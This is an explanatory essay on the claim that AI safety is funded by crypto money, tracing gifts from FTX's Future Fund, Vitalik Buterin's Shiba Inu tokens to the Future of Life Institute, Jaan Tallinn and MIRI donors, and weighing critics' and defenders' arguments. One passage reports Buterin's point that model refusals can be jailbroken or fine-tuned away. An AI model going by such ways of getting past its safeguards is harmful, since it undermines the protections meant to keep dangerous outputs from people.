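# The claim that AI safety is funded by crypto money

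## What the claim says and which crypto donors it rests on

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. AI companies do some of this work, and nonprofits do much of the rest. The nonprofits depend on donations, most of which come from a fairly small group of wealthy donors. Many of these donors come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where giving does the most good. Their main worry is often existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of them also made or hold large sums in cryptocurrency, and critics of the field often reduce this to the claim that AI safety is funded by crypto money.

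People who make the claim nearly always cite the same donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, financed a grantmaking fund that was active from February 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum blockchain, gave an enormous quantity of crypto tokens created as a joke to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on AI and other extreme risks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, holds crypto and is one of the longest-standing donors to AI safety. Several people have also given crypto tokens to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits.

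People who repeat the claim can mean different things by it. Some mean that crypto pays for most of the field. Others mean only that crypto was a major source of funding for certain organisations in certain years, which is much easier to show. Others are making a moral point, that crypto money discredits the work whatever its share of the total. A tax filing can settle whether crypto was a major source for FLI in 2021, but it has almost no bearing on the field as a whole, and no filing could settle the moral point.

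"Crypto money" is just as loose a term. In the simplest case, a donor gives tokens and the recipient sells them, as happened with Buterin and FLI. A donor can also give from a fortune made in the crypto business, as Bankman-Fried did. Others, like Tallinn, got rich some other way, put part of their wealth into crypto, and give from the whole. Counting all three kinds produces the biggest total, but it's hard to say what that total would measure.

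A gift of crypto tokens has a book value, which is what the tokens were worth on paper when they arrived, and a realised value, which is what they sold for. The two may be close for a widely traded coin, but they can be very far apart for a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and whose price depends on attention.

### FTX and the $530 million figure

Bankman-Fried had promised to give away his entire fortune, which one estimate cited by Fortune (2022) after the collapse put at more than $22 billion. He gave through the FTX Foundation, its Future Fund, and Building a Stronger Future, a family foundation he set up with his brother Gabe. Much of the money had no connection with AI. For instance, the family foundation awarded a $5 million grant to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

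The Future Fund was the vehicle that mattered most for AI safety. In its first public update, in June 2022, the Future Fund (2022) reported that it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, since launching less than four months earlier. Its own staff picked 25 of them, worth about $73 million, more than half the total. An open call drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 awards, worth about $26 million. The remaining 168, worth about $31 million, came through "regranting", an experiment in which the fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

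Only $20 million of the $132 million, or 15%, went to the 76 awards that the fund classed under artificial intelligence. The fund gave more to effective altruism ($34 million) and to work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million). Among the AI awards, more than 20 university students got $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, and his collaborators got $1.5 million to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, got $5 million for its work on Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model.

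A later estimate puts the Future Fund's AI safety giving at about $32 million for February to August 2022. This is compatible with the fund's own figure of $20 million, because the estimate covers about two more months and some awards under other headings, such as programmes for students, plausibly count as AI safety.

People also cite a much larger figure from the New York Times, which in December 2022 counted more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put into AI-related companies, labs, think tanks and individual researchers. Roughly $500 million of that was FTX's purchase of shares in the AI company Anthropic in the spring of 2022. The remaining $30 million or so is close to the $32 million estimate.

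FTX received Anthropic shares for its money, so the purchase was not a grant. When FTX went bankrupt, the shares passed to its estate, which sold them in two lots in 2024, for about $884 million and then about $450 million. The creditors therefore received more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. Still, I don't see how anyone could deny that crypto wealth helped to build Anthropic.

But the $500 million financed an AI company, and none of it went to the nonprofits that critics usually have in mind.

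Some of the real grants did not stay with their recipients either. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and US law lets a bankruptcy estate demand back, or claw back, certain payments made in the two years before a filing. Charities are in a weak position to resist because they gave nothing of equal value in return for the money. The Future Fund made all its payments within those two years. The estate sought to recover $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, had received between May and September 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, returned its $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. AI safety groups therefore kept less than the full $32 million.

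### How a joke token became an endowment

Buterin's gift began with a marketing trick. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a memecoin that imitates Dogecoin, sent a huge share of their tokens to his wallet without asking him, which they could do because anyone can send tokens to an Ethereum address. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI war chest* (Malwa, 2026), citing a post by Buterin, reports that the creators wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply. The price rose sharply, and his unwanted holding reached a book value of more than $1 billion.

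Buterin wanted to get rid of his SHIB before the bubble burst. He sold what he could for ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He still had a large amount of SHIB, so he gave half of it to CryptoRelief, a Covid relief fund for India, and the other half to FLI, which had shown him a plan that covered all the major existential risks.

He expected FLI to get $10–25 million for its half, which was a reasonable guess because SHIB's market was thin. Book value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which may come from a trade of a few thousand dollars, and anyone selling a large part of the supply soon runs out of buyers at that price. But FLI got roughly $500 million, 20 to 50 times what he had expected, and CryptoRelief did about as well. The $1 billion in the headline covers both halves, so only about half of it reached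 an organisation that works on AI.

The official value of FLI's half is higher again. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported FLI's final figure as $665.8 million, which is book value. FLI's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, allow a rough check of the realised value. In 2021 FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. It had entered the year with only $2.4 million, so practically all of that loss must have come from the gift. Subtracting it from the book value leaves about $542 million. FLI reported another $90.0 million in losses on sales in 2022. If those were all losses on leftover SHIB, the realised value drops to about $450 million. If they came from securities that FLI had bought with the proceeds, it stays near $540 million. Buterin's "roughly $500 million" falls between these two estimates.

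The table shows what happened next. Its figures for 2020 to 2024 come from ProPublica, and those for 2025 from the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
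| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

FLI mostly transferred, rather than spent, the half a billion dollars that had left its accounts by the end of 2022. Its financial accounts show $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations that year, and the biggest recipients were its own affiliates. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile, which draws on the tax filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million for the Future of Life Foundation, which sets up new organisations. FLI's spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to nonprofits that mainly manage assets and to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. Much of the remaining $185 million or so in grants probably went to such nonprofits or to the fund.

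The Lightcone Foundation is in effect a reserve. Its 2022 filing, which Siviq reproduces, lists four board members, all founders of FLI: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. At the end of that year the foundation had $147.7 million, most of it in publicly traded securities, while FLI held $28,400 in digital assets. So at least this part of the gift was no longer in crypto by then, and a fall in token prices could no longer reduce its value much.

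Since then the money has been flowing back to FLI. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* show $21.1 million in contributions for 2024, of which $21.05 million arrived as investments. Kindora lists a Lightcone grant to FLI of exactly that size. FLI's *Finances* page for that year lists about $85,000 from individual and new donors. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million and all other donors together gave about $37,000. Adding up FLI's contributions year by year therefore counts much of Buterin's gift twice. The 2021 windfall was still paying for nearly everything FLI did in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

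Some of the money went to outside researchers early on, through a $25 million grants programme that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced in July 2021 with Buterin's funding. FLI's current *Finances* page describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in decisions. He has had no evident control over how the money is used, and in March 2026 he publicly criticised FLI's turn towards political campaigning.

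### Tallinn's mixed fortune

Tallinn fits the label worst. He made his first fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. He then invested early in the AI companies DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and Anthropic, whose first large funding round he led in 2021. He has also held a good deal of cryptocurrency, including ether. He now gives most of his AI safety money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs regular grant rounds. He has also given to FLI and sits on its five-member board.

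We can't tell from this which asset paid for a given grant. Suppose Tallinn sells $1 million of ether to fund a nonprofit and keeps his Anthropic shares. The dollars came from crypto, but he could spare the ether partly because the shares had made him richer. If he had sold shares and kept the ether, the same grant would look like AI money. He may also have bought either asset with money he made from Skype.

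His giving pledge for the early 2020s makes it even harder to tell how much of his giving came from crypto. It set his minimum for each year at 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price, so a low of $2,000 would commit him to $40 million. The pledge tied his minimum to the crypto market, but he could raise the money from any source. Without a dated record of what he held and sold, any percentage given for the crypto share is a guess.

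### MIRI and the boom years

MIRI's case is clearer, because its crypto donors mostly gave actual tokens. In 2014 Jed McCaleb, a co-creator of the Ripple payment network, gave it about half a million dollars' worth of Ripple's token, XRP. In 2017 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $1.01 million in ETH, and Buterin was a major supporter of that year's fundraiser.

In the spring of 2021, the anonymous investor donated again, giving MIRI 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry votes in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that runs a currency with a stable price. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829 and announced the gift as its largest ever in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The day before the announcement, Buterin had sent MIRI 1,050 ETH, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts came to nearly $20 million. MIRI's largest grant until then had been about $7.7 million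 in 2020 from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Under the terms of the MKR gift, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million only from 2025. Crypto therefore made up a much larger share of MIRI's income in 2021 than of its spending that year, and gains from one good spring in the token markets supported the institute for at least four more years.

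MIRI says in a footnote to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that crypto-linked donors have given substantial support in boom years, and that the slump in late 2025 may have reduced this source. The footnote gives no yearly figures, but the large gifts of 2017 and 2021 both came in booms. The December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from SFF, against a goal of $6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million, about three times the fundraiser's total.

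## The case that crypto money built and taints the field

The critics who cite these gifts have little else in common. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, and want companies to build narrower, better-tested systems. Opponents of AI regulation want companies to build faster. Journalists have mostly wanted to know who pays for influence over governments. Nearly all of them name Bankman-Fried or Buterin, so several different arguments look like one.

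### Present harms and speculative ones

On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Wired, 2022). She had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Her essay argues that AI safety donors make AI more dangerous, which goes further than the usual complaint that they waste money on science fiction.

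In Gebru's account, rich effective altruists think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks, is probably inevitable, so they fund attempts to build a beneficial one. OpenAI began that way in 2015, with $1 billion in commitments from a group that included Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Its language model GPT-3 set off a race to build ever larger models, which produced hateful text and disinformation. Gebru would rather see money go to groups like Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori under a data licence meant to benefit Māori first.

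She names seven billionaire backers: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX. Only the last three made their fortunes in crypto. But some of her best examples involve FTX. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it, she writes, from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The Future Fund was sponsoring an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, with $100,000 in best-paper awards, a sum she had not seen in any academic discipline. She concludes that "research priorities follow the funding."

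The workshop is evidence of an incentive, since a prize that size might well sway a young researcher who is choosing a topic. But Gebru's claim is about the effect of that incentive, and the essay doesn't show that researchers dropped other work for AI safety because of the money.

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the donors part of a broader argument about seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL. These range from transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace all seven to twentieth-century eugenics. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises their argument that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these ideologies, and that this has motivated much of the work on AGI. On this account, talk of existential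 risk then lets AI companies call themselves safety organisations while they avoid responsibility for unsafe products.

The billionaires include Buterin, Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and Moskovitz, but also Musk, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation. Much of the "tens of billions" must therefore be money for building AI rather than for AI safety. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Crypto is a side issue in the paper Gebru co-wrote, and she told a Truthdig event that she was primarily interested in the eugenics angle.

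### What the newspapers found

The most quotable number, more than $530 million, came from The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* In December 2022, the article presented the whole sum as money for fighting the dangers that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues saw in AI. Nearly all of it had been spent on Anthropic shares. Bankman-Fried may have seen buying them as a way to fight those dangers, because Anthropic describes itself as a safety company, but a reader would naturally picture half a billion dollars in grants.

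*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item based on the Times's reporting, adds that the money was "given or promised" to more than 70 organisations. Excluding Anthropic, the average is less than half a million dollars per organisation. Two weeks before the Times, Fortune had more carefully described Bankman-Fried as a major donor both to projects trying to create super-powerful AI and to projects trying to make it safe.

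Bordelon's March 2024 article in Politico showed the significance of Buterin's gift to FLI, which FLI had disclosed in a European Union transparency filing that hardly anyone noticed. The gift gave an organisation with about two dozen employees finances comparable to those of the Brookings Institution, one of Washington's most prominent think tanks. Bordelon also showed where FLI had influence. Four groups with FLI money were advising the US government's new AI Safety Institute, and FLI's lobbyists had helped to get rules on general-purpose "foundation" models into the EU's AI Act. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told him that the licensing rules FLI favoured could protect the leading AI companies from smaller competitors.

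Politico's headline material described a network to "fixate governments on the AI apocalypse", and the article called the gift a "crypto-backed war chest". Both phrases suggest a lobbying campaign funded by crypto. But FLI spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, and its spokesperson said that its charitable status capped such spending at $1 million a year. At $1 million a year, the gift's book value would last for more than six centuries. Grants are the more plausible route to influence, because the cap on lobbying doesn't stop FLI from funding the experts whom governments consult. Bordelon established that FLI had funded some of the experts whom governments consulted. He didn't establish that they would have given different advice without the money, which would be very hard for any reporter to do.

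Bordelon found better evidence of intent in a November 2023 podcast, in which Tallinn said that safety research would not be ready in time and that he would now focus on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI PANIC*, has spent years mapping the groups that work on existential risk from AI. She counts hundreds and argues that this "inflated ecosystem" is "top down" and has never been a grassroots movement. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and puts the total at more than $1 billion, with Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor.

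Crypto takes Weiss-Blatt's total past $1 billion. In a post on X, preserved in the link collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that two summaries of the public data had come to $500 million and $883 million, but both had left out FLI's $665 million, which was a single gift from Buterin. Adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so the gift makes up more than half of the lower total and over 40% of the higher. Both totals count the gift at book value. With the $450–540 million that FLI probably realised, the lower total is only about $1 billion.

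In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, cited her work in a post on X to argue that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has paid to frighten them. According to Roytburg, Sacks sees this complex as a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires with backing from the likes of Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Sacks wanted as little AI regulation as possible so that American companies could beat China's.

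Sacks is unlikely to have objected to crypto money itself, since half his job was promoting the crypto industry. Bankman-Fried's name was useful to him because people associated it with fraud. FTX had been bankrupt for three years by 2025, so Bankman-Fried could have shaped opinion that year only through grants he had made in 2022.

His complaint also contradicts Gebru's. She thinks the donors have sped up a reckless race, while he thinks they are slowing a necessary one. The same people have funded both Anthropic and campaigns for strict rules, so each critic can find examples, but neither has shown which effect is larger.

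### What evidence the arguments need

The best-supported accusation is that FTX's gifts came from stolen money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven charges, and Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, puts the theft from customers and investors at $10 billion. Morris, in *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, counts $36.5 million in gifts to effective altruist organisations by mid-2022 and believes a high proportion of that money belonged to FTX's users.

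If a company already owes its customers more than it has, everything it gives away comes at their expense. The argument therefore doesn't really depend on tracing any one grant to a customer's deposit, which would be difficult. It depends on when FTX reached that point and which gifts came later. It also covers only FTX's money, and doesn't apply to Buterin, whose unwanted tokens came from their creators, or to the anonymous donors to MIRI.

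Effective altruists had encouraged Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", or seek a high income in order to donate it. Weiss-Blatt thinks his fraud showed that this idea is susceptible to the belief that the ends justify the means. That may be a fair reading of Bankman-Fried, but extending it to the movement's donors in general would require some evidence that they commit fraud more often than other rich people, and one case can't provide that.

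The best evidence for the claim that a few donors set the agenda concerns Facebook money. Five months before the FLI story, Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Fellows were working for all three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and more than $15 million that spring to the RAND Corporation, whose chief executive later recommended AI licensing to Congress.

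Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that all this would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. In an August 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it valued ideological diversity. Both supporters and critics of the network accept that it has also succeeded because Congress has very few staff who understand technology, so offices welcome experts whose salaries are already paid.

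Even clear evidence of influence would not settle who influenced whom. The philosopher Wenar (2024), a harsh critic of effective altruism, writes that a few philosophers "captured some big-bet billionaires", who then captured the philosophers. If he is right, the ideas came before the money that spread them.

The argument from Gebru's camp also depends on warnings about extinction drawing attention away from present harms, and researchers have tested whether this happens among the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments in which people read different accounts of AI's dangers. The University of Zurich reported that texts about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats, but they stayed much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This is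 evidence against the claim that the warnings distract the public. The experiments didn't test how senators divide their time or how foundations divide their budgets, and time or money spent on one danger isn't available for another.

The charge that donors manufactured public concern has weaker support. Sacks cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, and any of these could explain some of the gap. To attribute the gap to donors, he would have to show that American opinion of AI worsened after they began donating, and worsened most among people their campaigns reached.

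Weiss-Blatt herself has since undercut his argument. In her 2026 post "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", which appears in Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing, she reported on a study and wrote that years of "human extinction" narratives had failed to resonate. If so, those narratives can't be why most Americans distrust AI. This is compatible with her own thesis that the movement is top down, because such a movement can exist without persuading many people.

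The last argument is that people who got rich on tokens with no earnings behind them are used to long shots with enormous payoffs, so they will also favour causes that rest on small chances of enormous disasters. Critics tend to hint at this without working it out. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a related point that does not involve crypto. It warns that a focus on imagined catastrophes with "large hypothetical numbers" draws attention away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify.

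To show that crypto in particular matters, someone would have to compare crypto donors with other rich donors and find that crypto donors lean more towards existential risk. The available cases don't fit that pattern well. Buterin gave as many Shiba Inu tokens to Covid relief in India as to FLI. The Future Fund put only 15% of its early money into AI, although some of its other interests, such as recovery from catastrophe, were also speculative. The field's largest donor made his money at Facebook.

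### From crypto to Facebook and Anthropic

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a report on the money behind AI "doomers" that focused on Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's account of the report and calls that account deceptive. According to the Post, the network has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, but only $611 million, about a tenth of the spending, went to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, which may explain much of the rest. The Post's example of an AI safety organisation is FLI, whose endowment came from Buterin.

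Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a July 2026 attack on the movement, treats Bankman-Fried's fall as an old scandal that led many effective altruists to give up the name. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* revives the charge of manufactured concern, this time with a different funder. It targets Tarbell, which pays the salaries of AI reporters at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian and gets a significant part of its funding from Moskovitz's grantmaker. One could measure whether those reporters cover AI more pessimistically than their colleagues do, which would be better evidence than the payments alone.

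Other critics point to money from shares in the AI companies themselves. In April, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a Biden adviser had hired staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funder the paper called "a major investor in Anthropic". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. By August, Pirate Wires (2026) was warning about employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose pledged shares could provide "well over $100 billion" for philanthropy once the companies went public.

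This charge of self-interest is more serious than any made about crypto, because rules on AI could easily help or hurt an Anthropic shareholder but did nothing for the price of Shiba Inu. Without alleging a conspiracy, TNW argues that safety money now depends on the same handful of companies whose products the field is supposed to make safe, whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets.

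Bankman-Fried's name is still used in election campaigns. In March, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* that AI industry groups were tying Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, to Bankman-Fried's 2022 donor network. Bores had written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm back Leading the Future, one of the groups working against him.

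## The case that the link misleads

People who defend AI safety object to what critics infer from these gifts, especially the suggestion that rich donors made up the danger. Few of them deny that the gifts happened.

### Who pays and what is true

When Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on effective altruist billionaires, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. The spokesperson said AI also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". This reply addresses the charge of hostility to technology, but not Sacks's allegation that the foundation's grants changed public opinion.

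Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the issues the billionaires talk about. He also thought the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt described. Weiss-Blatt's map includes university labs, small nonprofits and blogs, which can use the same vocabulary without coordinating.

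Adelstein mainly argued that even AI developers see a few percent chance of AI causing human extinction, and that the agreement of some wealthy people doesn't count against that view. Philosophers call the mistake he has in mind the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

The essayist Scott Alexander, whose blog has many effective altruist readers, wrote *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) to answer a different suspicion, that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products or keep out competitors. Some of his evidence also applies to donors. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before McCaleb donated XRP to MIRI. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at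 large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

The critics' best answer is that donors can shape a debate without giving anyone orders. Suppose ten equally able researchers want to study AI, and five of them take the risk of extinction seriously. A donor who shares their concern funds those five and never contacts them again. All five write exactly what they believe. A senator's aide who then looks for research finds five papers on one side and none on the other, and may mistake the donor's preference for the balance of expert opinion.

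This answer applies to some of Alexander's evidence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, depends on AI safety donors. Those donors didn't choose the researchers' answers, but the survey might not have happened without them. Alexander also cites Paul Christiano as an independent expert. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that later returned its FTX grant. He was independent of the AI companies, but his nonprofit needed donors.

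How much the funding matters depends on why someone believes in the risk from AI. A person who has worked through the technical arguments can ignore who paid for them. Someone persuaded mainly by the number of experts and institutes has good reason to ask who funded them, although the answer wouldn't show that the experts are wrong.

### Buterin against the institute he made rich

Crypto donors don't always share an agenda with the groups they fund, though critics often write as though they do. Buterin's dispute with FLI is the clearest example. On 13 March 2026 he published a long post on X about his 2021 gift to the institute. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* explains that he did so because people kept tying him to its policy decisions.

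Buterin says the plan that won him over also included work for peace and what he called "pro-epistemics", helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. FLI later made cultural and political action its main method. According to Buterin, it justified the change by saying that AGI was approaching fast and that someone had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Malwa reports that Buterin raised his concerns with FLI several times before he went public.

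Buterin had two objections. The first was to large political campaigns as such. He wrote that well-funded, coordinated political action can provoke a backlash and can "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends that. Governments that restrict a dangerous technology also tend to exempt their own national security agencies. Buterin thinks those agencies are often a source of the danger, and he cited leaks from government laboratories.

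Buterin's second objection was to the safeguards FLI favoured. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes him describing FLI's main approach to biological risk, which was to build guards into AI models and DNA synthesis machines so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. He called this "a very fragile solution". Users can jailbreak a model by wording a request to get past the safeguards, or fine-tune it by training it further until it stops refusing.

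He feared that anyone who relied on such guards would end up wanting to ban open-source AI, and then wanting one "good-guy" company to dominate the world. The first step is plausible, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can train the refusals away. A government whose policy depends on refusals therefore has a reason to restrict publication. The second step is weaker, because a government could ban open models and still leave several companies competing with closed ones.

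Buterin still praised FLI's research into how to keep AI from concentrating power, and a "pro-human" declaration that had brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians. But he had recently committed about $40 million of his own money elsewhere, to research on secure hardware and systems that could improve privacy and cybersecurity, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. That is about a twelfth of what FLI had raised from his unwanted tokens.

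He returned to the idea of a single good company on 28 November, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", asks employees of a leading AI company who believe it is recklessly building something that could end the world to resign and publicly explain why. Alexander had written against it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supported a global pause and objected to people who pushed only or mainly for resignations.

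Buterin criticized Plan C, the fallback that Alexander wanted to keep available. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety would race ahead of the others, then pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent. They would put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last moment before their rivals caught up. Buterin considers Alexander one of his heroes, but he thought the plan amounted to the same thing as cruder calls for American dominance, because in both, people who are sure they are the good guys build the dangerous thing first.

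Buterin used one of Alexander's own distinctions against him. Alexander had compared logical debate to an asymmetric weapon, which works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. By that standard, racing to build AI is a symmetric weapon. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that Buterin expected an arms race if several labs adopted the plan, because each would see the others as a threat. He proposed public access to models, combined with defences spread across society, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

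Alexander replied within days. His first choice was a pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both failed, he didn't think the better side should give up, just as he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) instead compared joining the race to a safety company building a doomsday device because its staff are nicer than the competition's.

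All this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a crypto billionaire is steering AI policy through FLI. Buterin's background shows, if anywhere, in his distrust of central control and his liking for cryptography, both of which made him more suspicious of FLI's campaigns.

Yet critics have a strong reply based on the same story. Most nonprofits that change their strategy have to persuade their donors again the following year. FLI already had the money, so it could carry on after several warnings from Buterin without losing funding. FLI writes that the endowment "helps guarantee the independence" it needs. The endowment does make it easier to refuse money from large technology companies, as FLI does, but it also means that no outside donor can stop FLI's leaders from making a mistake.

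Buterin does not control what he funds, but his case doesn't represent every crypto donor. Tallinn helps to govern FLI, and the donor of MIRI's MKR tokens limited how fast MIRI could spend the money. Neither fact shows improper control.

### What FTX's grantees could have known

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a public statement, five people, including the fund's leader, Nick Beckstead, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said they were shocked and saddened by the news. They said they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that had financed their grants, and they condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. They could no longer process grants and expected the fund would fail to honour many of its commitments.

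The defence is very strong for ordinary grantees. A student who received a few thousand dollars for a summer of research had no access to FTX's books. Professional investors such as Sequoia Capital and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, had far more reason to look closely, and together those two lost hundreds of millions of dollars. It is unreasonable to expect a research nonprofit to find a fraud that they missed.

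The people who ran the fund or lent Bankman-Fried their reputations are harder to defend. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that his former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists, including MacAskill and Beckstead, about him in 2018 and 2019. The complaints arose from a bitter split at Alameda Research, his trading firm, and included dishonesty and careless handling of money. Within days of the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone around the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself.

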